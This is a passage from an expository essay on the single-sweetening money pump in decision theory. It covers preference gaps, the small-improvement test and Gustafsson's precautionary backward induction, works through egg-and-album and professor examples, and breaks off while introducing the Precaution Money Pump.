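# The single-sweetening money pump and what it shows about preference gaps

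## Preference gaps and the test of a small improvement

The single-sweetening money pump is an argument in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. It concerns an agent that prefers A+ to A, because A+ is A with some small extra, but cannot rank either against a third option, B. By trading among the three, such an agent can end up with A when it could have had A+, or pay money only to get A back. Some philosophers conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational, while others find nothing wrong with them and look for the fault in how the agent chose.

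A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent, choosing by its preferences, ends up paying for what it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend expected utility theory. On that theory, a rational agent ranks its options as if it had given every possible outcome a number and preferred the option with the higher probability-weighted average. The single-sweetening pump depends on the agent failing to rank some options, which the theory's Completeness axiom forbids. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called this axiom perhaps the most questionable in utility theory, inaccurate about real people and hard to accept even as a demand of rationality (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

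### The basic relations

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written X ≽ Y, and define the others from it:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X is at least as preferred as Y, but the reverse does not hold. "Prefers" without further comment means this.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: each is at least as preferred as the other.
- Preference gap, X ∥ Y: neither is at least as preferred as the other.

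(The symbols vary. Lederman writes a gap as ⋈ and uses ∥ for the opposite case, in which the agent can compare the two.)

Completeness is the axiom that, for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. It allows indifference and strict preference in either direction, but rules out preference gaps. Transitivity is the axiom that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The agent in the single-sweetening money pump satisfies Transitivity but not Completeness.

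Preference gaps and indifference are both symmetrical, and in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Gustafsson points out that if one took an agent who obeys expected utility theory and relabelled all its indifference as gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before. The distinction needs a practical test to be useful, and he and most others look at how the agent responds when one option gets slightly better or worse.

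### The small-improvement test

Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or her long-lost wedding album (B), and she prefers neither to the other. Now someone adds a dollar bill to the egg. The egg with the dollar is A+, a *sweetening* of A, which means a version that is better in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. (A *souring*, A−, is slightly worse in one such respect.) She prefers A+ to A, but she may well still have no preference between A+ and B.

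She also has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If someone adds a bill to one pot, she prefers that pot, and if someone removes a bill from it, she prefers the other. When a person is indifferent between two options, any such change, however small, decides which one she prefers.

The egg and the album therefore cannot be a case of indifference, provided that her preferences are transitive. The argument has three premises:

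1. She prefers A+ to A.
2. She prefers neither A nor B to the other.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.

Suppose she were indifferent between A and B. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which premise 1 excludes. So she would have to prefer A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. She is therefore not indifferent between A and B, and by premise 2 she has no strict preference between them either, so she has a preference gap (A ∥ B).

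The same premises imply a gap between A+ and B. If B were at least as preferred as A+, the agent would prefer B to A, because she prefers A+ to A. That would contradict premise 2, so B is not at least as preferred as A+. If A+ were at least as preferred as B, she would therefore prefer A+ to B, which would contradict premise 3. So she has the pattern that the money pump needs: A+ ≻ A, A ∥ B and A+ ∥ B. Unlike indifference, gaps are not transitive, since A and A+ each stand in a gap with B but she prefers A+ to A.

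The proviso about transitivity matters because the three premises by themselves show only that the agent has either a preference gap or intransitive preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. He cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but he can tell three from one and prefers three. If A is the cup with one lump, B the cup with two and A+ the cup with three, all three premises are true of him. Yet he has no preference gap, because he is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, and his indifference is not transitive. There is little reason to suspect intransitivity in the case of the egg and the album, since the woman can easily tell the egg from the album and she notices the dollar.

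Adding a dollar to the egg or the album does not make the agent prefer it to the other, but adding a million dollars probably would. Lederman observes that defenders of incomplete preferences generally accept this: for most pairs in a gap, a large enough improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. One can also imagine a gap that every sweetening or souring breaks, however small. Gustafsson proposes to treat such a pair as a case of indifference. He stipulates that a real gap survives at least some souring of one of the two options. He also makes the substantive assumption that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other, reasoning that whatever perplexes the agent about the comparison should perplex her symmetrically.

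According to Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the small-improvement test in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce gave a version for preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in *The Good and the True* (1974). In the 1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joseph Raz gave versions about value, which ask whether one thing is *better* than another rather than whether somebody prefers it. Raz's 1986 example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* (1997) to a volume of essays on the subject, raises the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars and asks whether the improved musical career must now be better than the legal one. It seems rational to say no. She later named this the "Small Improvement Argument".

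Chang does not think that it proves the careers incomparable. She thinks they may be "on a par", a further positive relation that is neither betterness nor equality. Others attribute such judgments to ignorance or vagueness. The derivation above, though, concerns preferences and relies only on the agent's three attitudes and transitivity, with no assumptions about value.

### Why having to pick does not show indifference

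A common objection is that gaps cannot exist because people always end up choosing something. If the woman is repeatedly offered the egg or the album and always takes the same one, she prefers it. If she tosses a coin or wavers, she is indifferent. On this view, preference and indifference account for all her choices, so there is no behaviour left for a gap to explain.

Repeated choices between A and B can't distinguish indifference from a preference gap, because an agent may toss a coin in either case. A better test is to offer B against A+, which is A with a small improvement such as added cash. An indifferent agent will now choose A+ every time, while an agent with a gap may keep tossing a coin. But an agent with a gap might also choose A+ every time, perhaps because she habitually takes whichever option comes with cash. Continued wavering is therefore rather good evidence of a gap, but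 consistently choosing A+ is only weak evidence against one.

Chang makes a related point about a judge at a piano competition. Suppose the two finalists, Anastice and Beatrice, cannot be compared in musical talent. The judge must still give one of them the prize, and she may be able to justify her choice on other grounds, such as whose win would please the event's sponsor. Her decision does not show that the two are comparable in talent.

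The objection has some force against anyone who holds that preferences are just choices between pairs. Lederman distinguishes preference as a psychological attitude, which one would expect to be incomplete, from the "revealed" preference that economists read off from choices, which one would not. The single-sweetening money pump is about attitudes. On Gustafsson's account, to prefer one option to another is to be disposed to rank them that way in one's mind if one were to compare them. Nobody needs to have ranked every possible pair in advance, just as a calculator does not store every sum. A preference gap is therefore different from never having thought about the options, and the woman with the egg and the album has thought about them and still not ranked them.

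### Two rankings that must agree

A simple model produces the whole pattern. Imagine that the woman ranks things in two ways. Her *market* ranking gives most weight to what a thing would fetch, and her *family* ranking gives most weight to what it means to her relatives. She counts X as at least as preferred as Y only if X scores at least as high on both rankings. Write the market score before the family score:

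- A (the egg) = (10, 0)
- B (the album) = (0, 10)
- A+ (the egg with a dollar) = (11, 1)

The added dollar raises A's score from 10 to 11 on the market ranking and from 0 to 1 on the family ranking, so she prefers A+ to A. The rankings disagree about A and B, and they still disagree about A+ and B, since A+ leads 11 to 0 on the market ranking and B leads 10 to 1 on the family ranking. If each added dollar raised both scores by a point, the gap would last through the ninth dollar. The tenth would bring the egg to (20, 10), level with the album on the family ranking and far ahead on the market ranking, and she would then prefer the egg.

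The preferences work out the same way whoever holds the two rankings. *Why Not Subagents?* gives them to two friends who must agree on a pizza, each with a veto over any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Anchovy is one friend's favourite of the three and the other's least favourite, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. Here mushroom is A, pepperoni is A+ and anchovy is B.

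Lederman uses the same rule for bundles of apples and oranges, and warns that it is too strict for many purposes. If the scores are plain quantities of two goods, every trade-off produces a gap, so an agent could not prefer to give up one apple for a thousand oranges. The problem is smaller if each score is already an overall judgment that weighs both goods. If the market ranking weighs money twice as heavily as sentiment and the family ranking does the reverse, losing a little money for a great deal of sentiment raises both scores, and the agent prefers the exchange. Gaps remain only where the two rankings disagree.

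A single ranking cannot represent the preferences that the agent's two rankings produce together. Suppose a utility function u gives a higher number to the preferred option in any pair, and equal numbers to both if the agent has no preference between them. She has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B, so u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) = u(B). Hence u(A+) = u(A). But she prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) must be greater than u(A), and no assignment of numbers satisfies all three conditions. We could instead drop the requirement of equal numbers and add up each option's scores, which gives 10 for A, 10 for B and 12 for A+. These totals match her preference for A+ over A, but they also rank A+ above B, although she has no preference between those two.

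*Why Not Subagents?* also proves a converse for finite sets of options. If a set contains no such trio, one can sort its options into classes, with no preference within a class and a consistent order between classes. Numbering the classes in that order gives a utility function that fits the preferences. This agrees with Gustafsson's decision to treat the thinnest gaps as indifference, since the gaps that make a difference to the theory are those that survive a small improvement.

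### Choosing once and choosing in sequence

An agent with gaps needs a rule for choosing when no option is best. The usual rule is that an agent may choose an option if it prefers no other available option to it. Gustafsson calls this the Maximization Rule. Andersson and Hsieh, following the economist Amartya Sen, contrast it with *optimization*, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other. For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, the two rules permit the same choices from any finite menu, but they can permit different choices when there is a gap. Between the egg and the album, an optimizer has no permissible choice, since neither is at least as preferred as the other, while a maximizer may take either.

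Chang accepts neither rule. She holds that a choice is justified only if it rests on some positive comparison between the options, so no choice between truly incomparable options is justified. Most of the debate about the money pump nevertheless assumes the Maximization Rule, under which whether an option is permissible depends on what else is on offer. An agent offered A, A+ and B may take A+ or B but not A, though it may take A if offered only A and B. This matters in the money pump because trades change what is on offer.

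Decision theorists represent a series of choices as a *decision tree*. Each point where the agent must choose is a node, and each option is a branch from that node to either another node or a final holding. In money-pump arguments the agent knows the whole tree from the start, because otherwise the agent might lose only because someone else was better informed.

A *myopic* agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. Gustafsson illustrates this with a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. He holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean offers him three swaps in turn, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. Each swap costs $20.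 Because he considers each swap on its own, he accepts all three and ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

An agent that uses *backward induction* starts at the end of the tree, works out what it would choose there, and uses that answer to decide what to choose at the node before. If the professor knows that there will be exactly three offers, he can predict that he would accept the last one. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship and $60 poorer, and he would rather keep the assistant post. So he pays $20 for the assistant post, because he prefers it to what he had, and declines the middle offer.

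His foresight works because he has a definite preference at every node, so he can predict exactly what he will do. An agent whose last choice is between A and B has no such prediction to reason backward from, because it may permissibly choose either one.

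## How trades among A, A+ and B produce a loss

The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can lose by trading in three ways, depending on what she holds at the start and what a trader offers her first. As before, A is the egg, A+ is the egg with a dollar, and B is the album. In each case, she knows all the offers in advance and her preferences stay the same. When she has a preference gap between two options, she may take either.

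### The downward sequence

She starts with A+.

1. The trader offers her B for A+. If she refuses, she keeps A+ and the trading ends.
2. If she accepted, he now offers her A for B. She ends with A if she accepts and with B if she refuses.

She has no preference between A+ and B, so she may accept the first offer. She has none between B and A either, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she ends up with the same egg and has given up the dollar for nothing.

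The scores from the two-ranking model show how two acceptable swaps can add up to a loss. Going from A+ (11, 1) to B (0, 10) lowers her score by 11 on the market ranking and raises it by 9 on the family ranking. Going from B to A (10, 0) raises her score by 10 on the market ranking and lowers it by 10 on the family ranking. Each swap raises her score on one ranking, but together they leave her a point lower on both. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the agent's position in much the same way in an example that *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses, with one ranking supporting the first trade, the other supporting the second, and both opposing the two together.

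Gustafsson calls this arrangement the Single-Souring Money Pump. He labels the options differently, so that his agent starts with A and may end with A−, a soured version of A, but the trades are the same. He credits the idea to Chang, who in 1997 imagined that she was about to drink a cup of hot, freshly brewed tea. Somebody offers her coffee for it. She cannot compare the two for taste, and she accepts. Before she has taken a sip, the same person offers her another cup of tea for the coffee, a little cooler and less fresh than the first. She cannot compare this tea with the coffee either, so she accepts again and ends up with tea she considers definitely worse than the tea she started with.

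The loss in this example is one of taste, not money. Chang suggests that repeating this pattern across many choices and values would leave people with lives barely worth living. She calls somebody who lets this happen a "merit pump". She rejects the view that choices between truly incomparable things can be justified, and argues that philosophers who hold it must explain why the person is not justified in making both swaps, with an explanation that isn't devised just to avoid this problem. She grants that some of them may have one. Elijah Millgram, for instance, ties the justification of a choice to what the person has learned from earlier choices.

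On Chang's own alternative, the tea and the coffee may be "on a par". Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argued that a money pump can also exploit an agent whose options are on a par, given a few plausible premises. The central premise is that value guides choice, so an agent may not take the less valuable of two things. Gustafsson replies that Peterson treats the agent as myopic, and that an agent with foresight can block the pump.

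### The upward sequence

She starts with A.

1. The trader offers her B for A. If she refuses, she keeps A and the trading ends.
2. If she accepted, he now offers her A+ for B. She ends with A+ if she accepts and with B if she refuses.

The bad result this time is that she keeps A by refusing to trade. She has no preference between A and B, so she may turn down the first offer. But if she had accepted both offers, she would have had the egg and a dollar, at no cost. Swapping A for B lowers her market score by 10 points and raises her family score by 10. Swapping B for A+ raises her market score by 11 points and lowers her family score by 9. Together, the swaps put her one point higher on both rankings.

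Authors name these arrangements differently. In the narrow sense, "single-sweetening money pump" means only the upward sequence of trades, and the downward sequence is called the "single-souring" pump. In the wider sense, the term covers any such series of trades, since they all depend on the one sweetening that separates A+ from A.

Avoiding a loss takes different kinds of planning in the two sequences. Gustafsson distinguishes a myopic agent from a *naive* one, which considers all the plans open to it, picks one whose result it finds acceptable, and starts on it without asking whether it will later abandon the plan. In the upward sequence, the possible results are A, B and A+. A naive agent rules out A because it could have A+ instead, so it accepts the first swap. It can then end only with B or A+, neither of which is dominated.

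The downward sequence has the same three possible results, and the naive agent again rules out A, but it may set out to get B. Once it holds B, it can no longer get A+, and because it doesn't prefer B to A, it may make the second swap too. To avoid the loss in the upward sequence, the agent only has to notice at the start that A+ is available later. In the downward sequence, it must either refuse the first swap because it might go on to make the second, or let having once had A+ influence what it does with B.

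### The paying cycle

She starts with A, at (10, 0). The sweetening adds 1 to both of her scores, and a payment takes 0.5 from both.

1. The trader offers to turn A into A+ for a payment of 0.5. If she accepts, she will be at (10.5, 0.5), which is higher than (10, 0) on both rankings. She therefore prefers to accept.
2. He offers her B for A+. Since she has already paid 0.5, accepting would put her at (−0.5, 9.5). The market ranking favours keeping A+ and the family ranking favours B, so she has a preference gap.
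3. He offers her A for B. Accepting would take her from (−0.5, 9.5) to (9.5, −0.5). The rankings disagree again, and she has another gap.

If she accepts all three offers, she ends up with the egg she started with and 0.5 less, which puts her lower on both rankings than before. The trader has his album and his dollar back, plus her payment. Any fee below 1 would work. At exactly 1, the upgrade would leave her at (10, 0), where she already was, so she would have no reason to prefer it.

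The trader can now start again. She paid for the upgrade with her own money, so the payment lowers her scores by the same amount whichever object she holds and leaves the differences between the objects unchanged. A still scores 10 more than B on the market ranking and 10 less on the family ranking, while A+ still scores 11 more and 9 less. The upgrade is still worth twice its price. So after any number of laps, she prefers to buy the upgrade and may then make both swaps, as she could the first time.

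In the second lap the paid upgrade only brings her back to (10, 0), and from the third lap onwards even the upgrade leaves her below her starting point. After *n* laps she holds the egg at (10 − 0.5*n*, −0.5*n*), which after twenty laps is (0, −10). The original album, with no debt attached, was (0, 10). The egg with its debts is now equal to the original album on the market ranking and 20 points worse on the family ranking, so she prefers the original B to what she has, although she began with no preference between A and B.

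These figures hold only if each payment affects her the same way as the last. If growing debt made her care more about what things would sell for, she might come to prefer the egg to the album outright. She would then refuse to trade A+ for B, and the cycle would stop.

Gustafsson's argument does not need the repetition. Some critics of money pumps object that the losses may be negligible. Following the philosopher Frederic Schick, Gustafsson answers that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free shows that something is wrong. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about, and an agent that does not care about money can lose it without being irrational.

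### How likely the loss is

A preference gap makes a swap permissible, but it doesn't determine how often the agent will make it. To give the loss a probability, one has to add a rule for settling gaps. Suppose that the woman tosses a fair coin whenever she has a gap, that she tosses it afresh for each offer, and that the trader makes each offer only once. Suppose also that she is myopic. The two sequences then end as follows:

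| Final holding | Downward sequence | Upward sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A (the dominated result) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the downward sequence, she ends with A only if she accepts both swaps, so the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the upward sequence, she ends with A if she refuses the first swap, so the chance is 1/2. If she were naive rather than myopic, she would have no chance of a dominated result in the upward sequence, as explained above.

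Biasing the coin lowers her chance of a loss in one sequence but raises it in the other. If she accepts each swap with probability *p*, her chance of ending with A is *p*² in the downward sequence and 1 − *p* in the upward one. An agent that never swaps across a gap (*p* = 0) always loses in the upward sequence and never in the downward one, and the reverse is true of an agent that always swaps (*p* = 1). No value of *p* makes both chances zero. If she expects to meet the two sequences equally often and cannot tell them apart, a fair coin is the best she can do, with an average chance of 3/8. To avoid both losses, she must let her choice depend on which sequence she is in, as it does under rules that tell an agent to choose by a plan.

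The cycle in which she pays requires her to accept two swaps, so if the trader offers each swap only once, she completes the cycle with probability 1/4. The chance that she completes it twenty times in a row is (1/4)²⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

The result is very different if the trader can repeat an offer she has refused. If she decides by tossing a fair coin, she accepts a swap after two offers on average. A lap contains two swaps, so it takes four swap offers on average, and twenty laps take eighty. Each lap also includes one offer of the upgrade, which she accepts at once. The chance that a lap is still unfinished after *n* swap offers is (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent after ten. These figures assume that the trader can make unlimited offers, that he never lets her go back from B to A+, and that she keeps tossing the coin however many laps she has completed. Under those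 conditions she is practically certain to lose, although she could have refused any of the swaps without going against her preferences.

### Why the swaps do not force the loss

In the best-known money pumps, the agent's preferences require every step. The professor's three swaps with the dean were of this kind, but he could escape the loss by thinking ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes another series, the Upfront Money Pump, in which thinking ahead does not help him. With the professor's contracts, it runs like this:

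1. The dean offers to let him keep the full professorship, with no further offers, for $20.
2. If he refuses to pay, the dean offers him the associate post in exchange for the full professorship.
3. If he refuses that as well, the dean offers him the assistant post in exchange for the full professorship.

The professor reasons backward. If he received the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with the assistant post. He prefers the associate post to that, so he would accept the second offer. So if he refuses to pay now, he will end up as an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so he pays $20 for a contract he already holds. His preferences determine each choice, so an exploiter who knows them can count on the payment.

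This is a *forcing* money pump, meaning that rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. A pump is *non-forcing* if no step is irrational but the agent could rationally refuse at least one. All three arrangements with the egg and the album are non-forcing. In the downward and upward sequences, her preferences between the objects on offer do not require any of the steps that lead to A. In the paying cycle, they require only the upgrade, and if she stops there, she has paid 0.5 for a sweetening worth 1.

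Gustafsson distinguishes steps that rationality positively permits from steps that it merely does not prohibit. He thinks an agent that is indifferent between two options is permitted to take either. If the agent instead has a preference gap between them, he would say only that neither choice is irrational. Others, including Peterson, hold that both choices are permitted in that case too. Gustafsson adds that this disagreement does not affect the money pump, since rationality does not prohibit the swaps on either view.

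The trader cannot make the woman's swaps required, rather than merely permitted, by adding a small bribe to each one. That would work on an indifferent agent, but a preference gap is insensitive to small improvements, and the pump depends on this insensitivity. Suppose again that each dollar adds a point to both scores. For the woman to prefer B to A+, the trader would have to add $11 to the album, which would bring it level with A+ on the market ranking and well ahead on the family ranking. For her then to prefer A to B, he would have to add $10 to the egg. He would be spending $21 a lap to collect 50 cents.

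In the main version of the case in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of a single lump of sugar also has a minor wish to eat less sugar, which decides the matter whenever two cups taste the same to him. The trader can take him through the same cycle as the woman. He pays to exchange one lump for three because three tastes better. He then exchanges three for two, and two for one, because each time the cups taste the same and the new one has less sugar. He ends up where he started with less money, although he preferred every exchange. His minor wish turned two cases of indifference into strict preferences, whereas a similarly minor consideration, such as the egg being easier to dust, would not make the woman prefer the egg to the album.

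Mongin (2012) observes that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference like this one, so it does not by itself show that every intransitive pattern of preference is irrational. The drinker who has no wish to eat less sugar has an intransitive pattern that the classic pump does not exploit. Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to extend the argument, which Mongin regards as the most interesting, replaced the original options with lotteries over them, arranged so that the agent had a cycle of strict preferences among the lotteries. The woman's case is further from the classic one because her preferences are transitive and she strictly prefers only the first of the three steps in the paying cycle.

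Because the agent isn't forced to trade, the downward sequence is also a poor scheme for an exploiter. Gustafsson notes that the agent may accept the first swap and refuse the second. The exploiter has then traded B for the agent's original holding, which may not be what he wanted, and the agent has no cause for complaint. In the paying cycle, the exploiter also risks selling the sweetening at half its worth to an agent who then refuses to swap. Gustafsson therefore also builds his case against gaps on a longer pump, which he argues does force an agent with gaps to pay.

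### Paying for nothing and missing a free gain

In both the downward and the upward sequence, the woman can end with A when she could have had A+, a shortfall of one point on each ranking. But in the downward sequence she gave up a dollar she had, whereas in the upward sequence she never had it. Some authors count only the downward loss as exploitation.

Gustafsson's definition depends on what would happen if the agent walked away from all the exploiter's offers. Under his Principle of Unexploitability, if an agent knows what offers it will receive and could keep X by walking away, it is irrational for it to follow a plan that leaves it with a less preferred souring of X. The woman violates this principle in the downward sequence, because she ends with A when walking away would have left her with A+. She also violates it in the paying cycle, because she ends with A and 0.5 less when walking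 away would have left her with A. She does not violate it in the upward sequence, because she walks away and keeps what she had.

The trader gains a dollar in the downward sequence if she makes both swaps, and he gains 0.5 in the paying cycle. In the upward sequence, he gains nothing from her mistake. If she refuses his first offer, no trade takes place, and if she accepts both offers, he loses a dollar.

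Gustafsson has a more general reason for not treating every dominated result as a sign of irrationality. He thinks that, in certain cases with infinitely many trades, this standard would condemn agents whose preferences are clearly in order. To illustrate the difficulty, a prize might grow by a dollar every day until the agent claims it, with the agent getting nothing if it waits forever. Whichever day the agent chooses, it could have had more by waiting one day longer. Every possible result is dominated, so a dominated result alone cannot show that the agent's preferences are at fault. Giving an exploiter money for nothing seems to him a separate kind of failing.

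This argument does not settle how to judge the upward sequence, which has only two choices. If an agent's strict preferences contain no cycles and only finitely many results are possible, at least one result is not dominated. One could therefore accept that dominated results are sometimes unavoidable in infinite cases and still fault an agent for reaching one in a finite case where it knew how to avoid it. Gustafsson's own argument also goes somewhat beyond exploitation, since he later assumes that giving up A+ and then choosing A over B is irrational even if walking away would have left the agent with B. That assumption does not cover the upward sequence either, because it applies only when an agent passes up the better version of a thing and later takes the worse one.

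*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* applies a broader standard, which doesn't require an exploiter. In its example, an agent chooses between two drinks that it can't compare, and may then keep its choice or exchange it for a slightly worse version of the drink it rejected. The paper describes an agent that makes the exchange as money-pumping itself. With the egg and the album, she would first choose between A+ and B+ (the album with a dollar), and could then exchange A+ for B, or B+ for A. Either exchange leaves her with something worse than she could have had. If she settles both gaps with a fair coin, her chance of this loss is 1/2, twice the chance in the downward sequence, because the loss can follow either first choice.

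*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* tries to capture what seems wrong with this in a principle. The principle says that a series of choices is less rational if the person making it knows it will end in a worse result than another available series would. It does not mention walking away or anybody's profit, so it applies equally to the woman who keeps A in the upward sequence and the one who trades A+ down to A. The paper later rejects the principle, for reasons about whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice.

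How well an agent can defend itself by refusing every swap across a gap depends on the standard used. Such an agent never gives up A+ for B, so no trader can get anything from it for free in the downward sequence. In the paying cycle, it buys the upgrade and keeps it. In the upward sequence, it keeps A every time. The agent is therefore safe in all three arrangements if exploitation is the only thing to avoid, but keeping A in the upward sequence counts as a failure on the broader standard.

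## The view that the gap itself is irrational

In the simple pump, the woman may trade A+ for the album and then refuse the second swap, which leaves the trader with no profit. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats this as a weakness in the case against preference gaps and tries to remove it in two stages. Gustafsson first argues that an agent with gaps must be cautious, which means not starting on trades that could leave it with less than it has and could not leave it with anything it prefers. He then constructs a series of offers in which this caution makes the agent pay for something it could have kept for free, and he concludes that the gaps are at fault.

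### Looking ahead with precaution

Ordinary backward induction breaks down when the last choice falls in a gap, because the agent cannot predict which option it will take. Gustafsson's version keeps both possibilities in view. For each branch, the agent lists every result it could reach by taking that branch and making no irrational choice afterwards. These are the branch's *rationally allowed outcomes*. Under *precautionary backward induction*, it is irrational to choose X over Y if two conditions hold:

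1. Some allowed outcome of X is less preferred than some allowed outcome of Y.
2. No allowed outcome of Y is less preferred than an allowed outcome of X.

In plain words, an agent should not take a branch that may turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better.

The table applies this rule to the three arrangements with the egg and the album. The first row follows Gustafsson's own application, and the other two extend his rule to the upward sequence and the paying cycle.

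| Choice | Allowed outcomes if she swaps | Allowed outcome if she doesn't | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward sequence, first offer | B or A | A+ | Keep A+ |
| Upward sequence, first offer | B or A+ | A | Swap A for B |
| Paying cycle, second offer | B or A, with 0.5 paid | A+, with 0.5 paid | Keep A+ |

In the downward sequence, swapping could leave her with A, which she likes less than A+, but not with anything she likes more. In the upward sequence, refusing could turn out worse than swapping but could not turn out better, so she gives up A and ends with either B or A+. In the paying cycle, she can tell in advance that she will stop after the upgrade, so buying it takes her from (10, 0) to (10.5, 0.5). She buys it and trades no further. She avoids a dominated result in all three arrangements without changing her preferences.

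Gustafsson also states a narrower rule, which he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can either take X or go on to a choice between a soured X and Y. If it does not prefer Y to the soured X, it must take X. This rule covers the downward sequence and the second offer in the paying cycle. It does not cover the upward sequence, where no soured version of A is on offer, so an agent that followed only the narrower rule could still keep A there. Gustafsson gives a detailed argument for the narrower rule. For the wider one, he relies on the thought that a risk with no possible gain is not worth taking, and he grants that this support is slightly less conclusive.

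### Why the first swap would be irrational

She may not need the precaution. If she takes the album, nobody can make her trade it for the egg later, and she can choose well when the offer comes.

Gustafsson's argument for the narrower rule is an answer to this. Applied to the downward sequence, it has five steps:

1. Giving up A+ and then choosing A over B is an irrational sequence of choices, since she knew all the offers from the start.
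2. If her beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice. This is the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By then A+ is out of reach, and she does not prefer B to A.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she in fact goes on to do. This is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. So the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

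On this account, "she can simply make it well" assumes that she would have a reason to keep the album at the second offer, but according to the third step, she would not. That step relies on decision-tree separability, which some defenders of gaps reject. Gustafsson supports the step by asking which choice she would regret. In the first swap, she turned down something she prefers to what she now has. In the second, she turned down only the album, which she does not prefer to what she now has.

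The fifth step corrects a view Gustafsson held in 2016, that the first swap is irrational if she makes the second but would have been permissible if she had kept the album. He now rejects this because it lets a later event settle whether an earlier choice was rational. Similarly, whether it was sensible to insure a house does not depend on whether the house later burns down. He still allows her predictions about what she will do later to affect what it is rational to choose.

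That concession invites an objection. Suppose she has a rule for settling gaps, the rule favours the album, and she is certain that she will follow it. She then seems to run no risk in taking the album. Gustafsson replies that none of his premises mentions her beliefs about the second choice, so her certainty leaves them all as plausible as before. Her certainty would matter only if departing from her rule were itself irrational, which separability rules out. The reply is right about the structure of the argument, but it makes the conclusion harder to believe. The argument implies that she is irrational to take the album even though she knows she will end up with it and does not prefer A+ to it. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to doubt one of the premises.

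### Must an irrational sequence contain an irrational step?

A critic could doubt the Principle of Rational Decomposition, one of the argument's premises. Gustafsson defends it by pointing out that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If rationality prohibited the sequence but none of its steps, the prohibition could never guide the agent away from completing it. Replying that the prohibition takes effect at the last step concedes the principle, because that step is then irrational.

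Several supposed counterexamples do not refute it. Suppose either of two medicines would cure a patient, but both together would poison him, and he takes neither. Taking either one alone would have been better, but taking both would have been worst of all, so two acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable pair. Gustafsson observes that cases with this structure raise a difficulty only if the patient makes both decisions at the same time. If he takes one medicine and then considers the other, the second dose is plainly the mistake. Warren Quinn's self-torturer does choose in sequence, accepting a long series of tiny increases in pain for money and ending in agony. Gustafsson sets that case aside because it depends on cyclic preferences, which he thinks a separate money pump shows to be irrational.

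Rabinowicz offers a counterexample much closer to the egg and the album, the case mentioned earlier in which each swap has the support of one ranking but both rankings oppose making both swaps. He holds that the sequence is irrational although neither swap is. Gustafsson objects that this treats the agent as myopic, since an agent that looked ahead would not judge the first swap by itself. Rabinowicz then suggests changing the case so that the agent is mistakenly confident that it will keep B. Gustafsson answers that the original difficulty remains, because a prohibition on the sequence still gives the agent no guidance at any moment.

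This answer seems weaker than Gustafsson's others. The agent with the mistaken confidence had a respectable reason for its first choice, and its second choice went against no preference. It knew every offer in advance, but not what it would do. One could agree that a prohibition on the sequence would have no effect, and conclude that no such prohibition exists and that the agent got a bad result because its forecast was wrong. Gustafsson would then lose the first step of his argument. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) suggests that rationality in action is a local rather than a global requirement. That fits Gustafsson's view that only individual choices can guide an agent, but it makes it less clear why a sequence of individually acceptable choices should count as irrational.

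### The Precaution Money Pump

If the argument for precaution succeeds, the agent is safe from the simple pump but not from every pump. In a set-up that Gustafsson takes from the economist Peter Hammond, as in the earlier case of the two drinks, the agent faces a risky choice whichever branch it takes first, so precaution cannot help. But an exploiter could not rely on this set-up either, because he might again end up swapping one good for another.

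The Precaution Money Pump removes that uncertainty. The woman starts with the plain egg, A. Each souring costs her $1, which lowers both of her scores by a point. The trader makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | Her scores | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−: she keeps the egg and pays $1 | (9, −1) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−−: she keeps the egg and pays $2 | (8, −2) | Offer 3 |
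| 3 | B: she swaps the egg for the album | (0, 10) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B−: she swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | (−1, 9) | She keeps A, at (10, 0) |

She can keep the egg for nothing by refusing four times. To see why she doesn't, one has to start from the last offer.

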